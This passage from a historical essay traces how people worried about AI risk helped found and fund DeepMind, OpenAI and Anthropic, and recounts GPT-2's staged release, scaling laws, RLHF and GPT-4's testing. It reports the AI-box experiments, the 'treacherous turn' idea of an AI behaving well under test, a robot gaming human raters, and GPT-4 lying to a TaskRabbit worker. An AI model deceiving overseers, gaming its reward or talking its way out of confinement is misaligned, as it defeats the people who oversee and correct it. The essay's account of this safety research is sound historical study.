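Yudkowsky looked back on this period in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. As a teenager he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so the sooner somebody built a superintelligence, the better. He then began to ask what would happen if he was wrong. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he was treating goodwill as something the designers would have to put into the machine. For a while he still expected to manage this himself. But he came to believe that making an AI friendly was much harder than making it powerful, and that a team that solved only the easier problem would probably get everybody killed.

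An obvious precaution is to confine an AI and only let it talk. Yudkowsky tested this in March and July 2002 by playing a confined AI in typed conversations, each with a volunteer guard who could decide whether to release him. Both volunteers let him out, as did a third in 2005. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it, and three volunteers in a role-play are a small sample. Even so, the experiments are a reason not to be certain that a person could never be persuaded.

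In 2007 the institute changed its mission from creating a friendly AI to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, though Yudkowsky still hoped that someone would eventually build AI safely. He and his colleagues also kept their ties to people who wanted AI soon. From 2006 the institute helped to run a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which attracted both people who feared superintelligence and people who were eager for it. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, were important early funders of this circle. It was one of the best places to look for a rich backer who would take a plan to build human-level AI seriously.

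### How DeepMind found its first investors

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was one of those people. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ended by discussing how dangerous superintelligent machines might be. At University College London he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had taken up neuroscience. In 2010 Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that equals or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking.

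Legg spoke publicly about his fears while helping to run DeepMind, a company whose purpose was to build human-level AI. In a 2011 interview published on the website LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He also gave even odds that somebody would build roughly human-level AI by 2028.

Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Cade Metz of *The New York Times*, in *Genius Makers* (2021) and later reporting, describes a party at Thiel's house during the conference, where Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting. He talked about chess, which Thiel also played seriously, rather than pitch the company in a crowded room. His theory was that the balance between the bishop and the knight makes the game rich. Thiel invited them back the next day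 to present their plans, and his fund invested £1.4 million.

Tallinn invested next. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, and he has said he makes investments like this one to stay close to the work and to displace money from people who do not care about safety. Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, also bought a stake. He told CNBC in 2014 that he was not looking for a return and wanted to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous.

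The people who worried about superintelligence had supplied one of DeepMind's founders, the conference, the introduction and much of the early money. Few other investors in 2010 would have taken a plan to build AGI seriously. But DeepMind would not necessarily have failed without this help. Hassabis was determined and persuasive, and he might have found a backer some months later, or raised money for something that sounded less ambitious and pursued AGI anyway.

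Tallinn's and Musk's reason for investing also had a weakness. A small shareholder can watch a company and advise it, but he cannot make it stop, and he has little say over who buys it.

### The ethics board that Google promised

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for around £400 million, according to newspapers. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk had tried to arrange a rival bid because he did not want Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to control the future of AI. DeepMind's founders wanted Google's computers and money. As part of the deal, they also got Google to agree to set up an ethics board to oversee how the company used DeepMind's technology.

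On paper, this was one of the most significant concessions anyone warning about AI had yet won. People worried about AI had made one of the world's richest companies accept a condition in return for the technology. But the companies never publicly named the board's members or described its powers, so outsiders could not tell whether it could block anything.

In Isaacson's account, the board met at SpaceX in 2015, and Musk attended. Musk's chief of staff at the time recalled coming away convinced that the board was worthless and that Google had no intention of accepting limits on its power. He worked for a rival, and Google's executives may remember the meeting differently. But there is no public record of the board ever overruling Google, and it seems to have lapsed after that meeting. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legal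 structure that would give them more independence, until Google turned them down.

DeepMind later created internal committees to review its research and hired safety researchers, but these are different from a board with outside members that the owner has promised to obey. The original board may have had its clearest effect on Musk, who within months was helping to set up a competitor.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico letter

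Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Many of its ideas had circulated for years among Yudkowsky's readers. Bostrom arranged them into a systematic case and gave them the backing of Oxford University Press. The book presents the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, which underlie most fears of losing control of AI. It also describes the "treacherous turn". A machine that has a goal its makers would forbid has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Its good behaviour under test would therefore be poor evidence of how it would act once it is strong.

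Bostrom also discussed races between AI projects. A project that is far ahead can pause to check its work, but when several are close together, one that spends time on safety may lose to one that doesn't. He wanted competitors to cooperate, and he wanted work on controlling machines to advance faster than work on making them capable. Unlike Joy, he did not ask researchers to give up AI. But wealthy readers could also conclude from his account that it matters enormously who is ahead.

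Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it in a blog post and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he called for governments to regulate its development.

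Meanwhile the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with others in 2014, was trying to win over AI researchers, many of whom found the warnings embarrassing. In early January 2015 it brought some of them to a hotel in Puerto Rico to meet people who were worried about AI. It kept journalists out so that nobody would have to defend a position in public. Hassabis, Legg, Bostrom and Musk attended.

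The meeting produced a mild open letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. An attached document set out the research questions in engineering terms: how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to make sure the specification is what people want, how to protect the system from attack, and how to keep the ability to correct it. Thousands of people signed the letter, including the founders of DeepMind. It did not ask anyone to slow down, so they could sign without changing their plans.

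The letter affected what people studied, but nothing suggests that it delayed any model. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it distributed about $7 million, mostly his, among 37 research teams. This was little compared with what Google was spending on AI, but a lot for a field with very few paid researchers. The letter also made it easier for a respectable computer scientist to discuss the danger without sounding like a crank.

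### Altman's plan for someone other than Google

Musk and Altman later fell out, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails in which they had planned it. OpenAI published others to defend itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order, starting with one Altman sent Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015.

Altman wrote that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the 50 best people in the field. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world, and said the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two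 hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman, like Kurzweil in his reply to Joy, started from the premise that the technology was inevitable. Kurzweil concluded that people should oversee it, whereas Altman concluded that he should build it. Altman's inference is weaker than it looks. People might be able to slow AI even if nobody can stop it, and a few extra years might matter a great deal to those working on control. A second well-funded laboratory might also make Google hurry. Altman addressed neither point in his email. He borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project, which Joy had used as his example of a race begun out of fear of a rival.

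In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because he thought spreading the power widely was the safest course. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technologists would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the right use was not obvious. Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, but proposed to hold it back until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all", and OpenAI launched that December without the letter.

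OpenAI's founders did plan some restraints. In a November email, which OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity. The rule covered only release, so it would not have prevented the laboratory from building such a technology or using it internally.

The emails from the last weeks before the launch are mostly about money and staff. Altman and Greg Brockman, an engineer and fellow founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. When Musk drafted the opening of the announcement, he wrote that its whole point was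 to attract talent. His version and Altman's both promised to benefit humanity and to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands, but neither mentioned that AI might kill people.

On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. He asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman recorded that the founding team, who had accepted $175,000 each, got $100,000 more the day after the launch. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or lose. He wanted urgency and a significant result within six to nine months.

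In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is left out of the published version, told Musk that making AI freely available would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The message linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, which argued that if AI improves very suddenly and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, openness helps whoever is least careful. Ilya Sutskever, the leading researcher whom OpenAI had hired from Google, largely conceded this. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant that everyone should benefit, but that sharing everything was good for recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed, replying only "Yup".

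### What the trial of 2026 added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit they had founded together. OpenAI answered that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. The exhibits included planning emails that were missing from the earlier releases. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises many of them.

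In October 2015, Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November, Musk suggested the name Freemind, to express the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief", and he was willing to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla.

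On the stand, Musk traced all this to a conversation with Page. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for preferring people. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult, and that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google. Musk had a stake in the case and the conversation was private, but he had been telling the story for years before the trial.

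Musk also claimed to have come up with the idea for OpenAI. The emails do not settle this. The earliest written proposal came from Altman, but the two men had spent weeks discussing their fears about AI before they founded the laboratory (Fortune, 2026). Altman had good reason to play down Musk's part, yet called him a "critical contributor" in his testimony, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, portrayed Musk as less devoted, telling the jury that he had turned up every few weeks and "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*).

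Musk had wanted OpenAI to be a careful alternative to Google. But in December 2016, a year after it was founded, he complained by email that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on course to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because the sense of urgency was not as high.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She limited what an expert could tell the jury about human extinction, and said it was ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) describes, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said that he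 would appeal. Because the jury decided only that the suit was late, the court never ruled on why OpenAI was founded or whether its founders had kept their word.

### Motive, effect and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

The emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than the testimony, because the founders wrote them in private and long before anyone sued. But Altman's first email asked Musk for help, and Musk was rich and had publicly compared AI to nuclear weapons, so Altman had good reason to emphasize the fear they shared. Altman's blog posts from earlier that year suggest that his fear was at least partly sincere.

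Most of the emails are about who would control a powerful AI, and comparatively few are about whether anyone could control it. In 2017, during the founders' negotiations over a new structure, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but thought the arrangement Musk wanted would let Musk himself become a dictator. Sutskever seems to have worried about the AI itself as well. In a call about the same negotiations, according to notes OpenAI has published, he suggested that the mission could be to minimise existential risk by building "friendly AGI". That was close to what the Singularity Institute had put on its tax forms in 2000.

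The documents show narrower effects. Fear of Google's lead brought Musk's money and several sought-after researchers to OpenAI, and within a day of its launch OpenAI and DeepMind were bidding for the same people. Since most of those researchers already worked on AI or were about to, their pay rises do not by themselves mean that more research got done. It is also impossible to tell from the emails what Google would have done without a competitor. Other kinds of evidence are therefore needed to judge whether OpenAI and DeepMind made advanced AI arrive sooner.

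On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI. Smoking Robot (2023) reprints the message.

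Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who had been accusing him of endangering the world, but his reasons can be checked separately. Metz's account of the party at Thiel's house supports what Altman said about DeepMind. On OpenAI, Altman knows firsthand what influenced his own thinking, but the founding emails in the archive never mention Yudkowsky, whose influence may have come mainly through Bostrom's book and through people who had read both men. The researchers who made neural networks work and the companies that paid for the computers have a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky to having done the most to accelerate AGI.

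Yudkowsky has treated OpenAI as a calamity and has shown no wish to take credit for it. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an unsigned blog post from Digitalwala India, recounts what he said on a podcast early that year about the time after OpenAI's creation. He said he had cried alone late at night and thought, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do."

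## Safety researchers inside the laboratories, 2016 to 2022

In June 2016, half a year after OpenAI's launch, six researchers, three from Google, one from OpenAI and two from universities, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used a cleaning robot as their main example and said little about superintelligence. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may learn to switch off its own camera. If they reward it for carrying a box across the room quickly, it may knock over a vase. Wiener had made much the same point with his bottle factory, but an engineer could set up these problems in a simulation and try to solve them.

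Dario Amodei, one of the six, joined OpenAI that summer to work on safety and soon also directed research on its largest models. Paul Christiano, another of the six, joined full-time in 2017. Both men thought AI might one day escape human control. Over the next few years, people at the laboratories who shared that worry helped delay several releases. They also did some of the research that made language models powerful and easy to use.

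### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had learned to do this from about eight million web pages and could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

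Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, explained the decision in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. Larger versions wrote more convincingly, so OpenAI adopted what became known as staged release, publishing the versions from smallest to largest and studying each one before deciding on the next.

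| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector of GPT-2's writing |

Between releases, four research groups studied the versions the public did not have. Under the contract, they had to show OpenAI a draft 30 days before submitting any paper, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

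The plan worked only as long as outsiders could not easily build the same model. In August two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected web pages by following links that Reddit users had voted up, as OpenAI had done. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most standard tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They reasoned that if they could do it, many others could too, and that the best tools for spotting machine-written text were themselves language models.

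Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2, but after other researchers talked to him, he accepted OpenAI's argument for withholding the model and changed his mind. For withholding to work, everyone else able to copy the model would have had to accept the argument too. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large.

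During the nine months, OpenAI gathered evidence about how GPT-2 might be misused. In a Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it published in November caught only about 95% of the largest version's texts. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Yet by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model. Readers also gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version that was already public. Other organisations had by then released larger models, and OpenAI said it had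 kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete test case.

GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. The delay could explain the lack of misuse, but the Brown students' copy had been on the internet since August and had not led to a wave of propaganda either. Solaiman and colleagues did find people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few seemed to have the skills, and most of the talk had died down by mid-May. The researchers attributed this talk to press coverage of the launch, so the warning itself may have given a few people the idea.

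Many AI researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), which reported the final release on 5 November, made light of the episode. Scholars were kinder. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats the staged release as an attempt to allow time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt. It also proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some people still recommended staged release. But a staged release can fail if someone leaks the model, as well as if someone replicates it. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but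 somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage.

GPT-2's staged release delayed public access to one model by at most nine months. It did not slow frontier development, because OpenAI and others kept training larger models. It did affect how some researchers published. Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face both held back their larger models in 2019, and Grover's developers also called their approach a staged release.

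### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020 ten researchers, nearly all at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The first author was Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and the last was Amodei. The team had trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, or how badly it predicted the next word. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models, the training data and the training compute grew.

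For compute, the curve was roughly L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The researchers saw the loss keep falling across a more than ten-millionfold range of compute, with no sign of levelling off, and the exact shape of the network hardly mattered. Before paying millions of dollars for a model, a manager could now estimate how well it would predict text.

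In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user who typed a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, could often get GPT-3 to continue the pattern without further training. From June, OpenAI sold access to the model over the internet rather than publishing it, and said this would bring in money and let the company cut off anyone who misused the model. Within two years Google, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all built larger models.

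Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, four of the ten people who wrote the scaling laws paper, later helped to found Anthropic, a laboratory whose stated purpose is safety. All four also worked on GPT-3, and Brown was first author on the paper that described it. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that he and his future co-founders were among the first to believe that models would keep improving almost without limit with more compute. He said they also believed that compute alone would never give a model good values, so somebody had to work on those separately. He has said elsewhere that they wanted larger models partly because the small ones were too weak for the safety methods they hoped to test.

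Without OpenAI's safety researchers, somebody else would probably have found the scaling curves. A team at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar ones in 2017, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020. But nobody had to build a model ten times larger than the biggest in existence. OpenAI did so first, and its example was probably more important than the curves.

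### Gebru's removal from Google

Large language models also worried researchers who study the harms AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, who had helped show that commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and other co-authors. They objected to the energy that training consumes and to data sets so large that nobody can say what is in them. They argued that text from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already dominate public life. They thought readers would mistake fluent text for understanding, when the model was only stitching together likely sequences of words. They asked researchers to weigh these problems before building larger models.

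Google used language models in its search engine and was developing bigger ones. In November its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google employees. She answered that she would take her name off if they told her who had objected and how they had reached the decision. Otherwise, she said, she would arrange a date to leave. She also complained about the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to colleagues. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led AI research there, said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

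More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the affair had caused. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell as well, accusing her of copying confidential files. It promised to change how it handled departures and reviewed research. Reuters had reported the previous December that the company was already giving papers on sensitive subjects an extra review and had asked some authors to "strike a positive tone".

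Google kept building large models. In January 2021 its researchers published one with 1.6 trillion parameters, though it used only a small part of them for each word. In May the company presented LaMDA, a model for conversation, and in April 2022 it announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

Google was slower to let the public use these models. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, executives turned down proposals to release a chatbot based on this work because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the chatbot's main developers left in 2021 to start their own company. Gebru and Mitchell had spent years arguing for such standards, and after the scandal an embarrassing chatbot would have been especially damaging. But Google also had a very profitable search engine to protect from a program that made things up, so it is unclear how much of its caution was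 due to the two women.

### The departures that created Anthropic

In late December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei, then its vice president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left with him or soon after, including his sister Daniela, who managed safety and policy, and Jack Clark, the policy director. In early 2021 they founded Anthropic. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time to return to theoretical work, and started a small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

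The usual explanation is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they objected to its growing commercial ambitions after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason. He told Fortune that a group of people shared two beliefs about scaling and safety, trusted one another and wanted to work together. That does not explain why they could not do so at OpenAI, which had let them build GPT-3. His later remarks suggest that they had lost confidence in how OpenAI's leaders made decisions, but neither side has published much evidence.

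Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states a broader motive. The company's founders thought AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident it would go well. They wanted to study the most capable models directly, which required building them.

Amodei told Fortune that at first the founders had no idea how they would make money. They still found investors, partly because of worry about AI, which had also helped to pay for earlier laboratories. In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. Most of the $580 million it raised the following year came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, also said he was worried about AI.

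### How human preferences became a training method

OpenAI kept a line of safety research that Christiano and Amodei had started there. In 2017 the two, with Brown, Shane Legg of DeepMind and others, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and a formula rewards it when it does well. But it is hard to write a formula for many things people want, such as a graceful backflip. The researchers let a simulated robot move at random and showed a person two short clips at a time, and the person chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do backflips.

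The method could also teach a system to win people's approval without doing what they wanted. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano wrote that most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the harder problem of what to do when people can no longer judge an AI's work. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers would start on that problem. He had considered simulating the human feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

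Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took longer to work on language. Christiano tried a prototype in 2017 that did not look promising. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving built up a team, which got RLHF working on language models in 2019. In early 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 only continued text. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, because on the internet such a sentence could well be part of a list.

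The team first had about 40 contractors write good answers to thousands of requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to each of some 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked each set of answers from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a second model to score answers. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The team adjusted the scores until these probabilities matched the contractors' rankings as closely as possible.

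In the last step, the language model answered new requests, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this training may lead a model to use odd phrases that the scoring model overrates, much as the robot hand fooled the camera. The team therefore subtracted points when the model's answers drifted too far from those of the version that had only imitated people.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, which was what the contractors judged, though it did not know more. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Training the large version this way took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The researchers presented this as good news for safety, because it meant that a company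 could make a model behave better at little cost. It also meant that a company could make a much better product just as cheaply.

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a newer model trained with nearly the same method, this time to hold a conversation. A million people signed up within five days.

### Christiano's defence and the objections to it

Eight weeks later Christiano published his defence of the research. Some people worried about AI thought RLHF had made AI profitable and so hastened the danger. Christiano accepted that the method made models more useful, but thought it had had little effect on revenue so far. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix the obvious faults. He also argued that as RLHF became more important to companies, it became more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway.

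He also thought it unwise to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing a simpler tax code so that the pain of paying taxes would make people resist new ones. He argued that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate what the models could do, and progress would be more abrupt once they found out. He expected most useful safety research to happen on models close to the dangerous level, so he preferred gradual progress to a sudden advance later.

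Critics also feared that RLHF hides problems, because a model trained to get high ratings from people may stop showing faults that it still has. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF for comparison, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers.

A critic who answered him online was astonished that he could call RLHF commercially unimportant so soon after ChatGPT, since RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as an extra $10 billion of investment. He pointed out that no laboratory focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, and that although Anthropic had built one, it had done so largely with people from OpenAI. He also remembered defenders of RLHF telling him that the work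 might not get done without them. If so, he argued, they could hardly excuse its commercial effects by saying somebody else would have done it anyway.

Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do it sooner or later, and that he still thought it was valuable. He credited ChatGPT's success mostly to how easily anyone could chat with it, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

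The two men's disagreement got something like a test in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing and it insulted and threatened some users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it to imitate good conversations, without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, imitation was no real substitute for RLHF, because no company could sell a product like that. But this was only a guess, and Microsoft had also launched in a hurry. The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence, and they support both sides, because the contractors liked the version that only imitated people much better than plain GPT-3, and liked the version with RLHF better still.

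Philosophers have since repeated the charge. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred write that RLHF and similar techniques have "arguably been crucial" to the commercial success of AI. They refer readers to Christiano for the details, though he disagrees with the charge. Christiano thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF, and that the best case against people like him was that they had helped to train large language models at all. That objection applies more to the scaling laws and GPT-3 than to RLHF, and his remarks about what the public would have noticed anyway do not answer it.

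### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

According to Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the people who had worked on it were in awe of it. Anthropic had about 50 employees, and Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make the company rich and famous, but he decided to keep testing it internally.

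Amodei told the story again on an Indian investor's podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic worried Claude would "kick off an arms race" and that the decision to hold it back was "very commercially expensive". NDTV's report on the same interview dates Claude's launch to March 2023. Anthropic said that by then the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

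Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but Anthropic's publications support the main fact. In April 2022 its researchers described a conversational assistant they had trained with RLHF, and put online a large set of the human preference data they had used. The company therefore withheld the assistant itself while publishing much of the method for building it.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in the summer of 2022 delayed its release by more than half a year. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, later praised this restraint in a paper that angered Altman. The decision did not prevent an arms race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT first, on 30 November. It could have postponed the race by a few months at most, and perhaps less. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard rumours that autumn of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that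 this was one reason OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT. If they were right, Claude helped to start the race even though Anthropic had not released it.

### The months before GPT-4

In late 2022 OpenAI was holding back GPT-4, a stronger model than any it had released. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company finished training the model in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour. An early version would give advice on planning attacks and finding illegal goods. OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests and built programs to detect misuse.

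Christiano's ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computers on its own. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. ARC concluded that the versions it tried could not yet keep themselves running without human help. But ARC had not tested the final version, which was better at some of the relevant tasks, and could not train the model further for these tasks.

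Safety was only part of what OpenAI gained from the wait. On its own tests, the finished model scored 19 percentage points higher than the best version of its predecessor at avoiding made-up answers to general questions, and 29 points higher on questions about a given text. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to achieve this. A company that cared only about customers would have wanted some of the same improvements, so the warnings cannot explain all seven months between August and March.

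OpenAI said that fear of a race was one of its reasons for spending six months on safety before launching GPT-4. It called the danger "acceleration risk", meaning that companies racing each other might lower their standards, spread bad habits and make powerful AI arrive sooner. It hired forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how different ways of launching the model would affect this risk. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or launched GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the same account.

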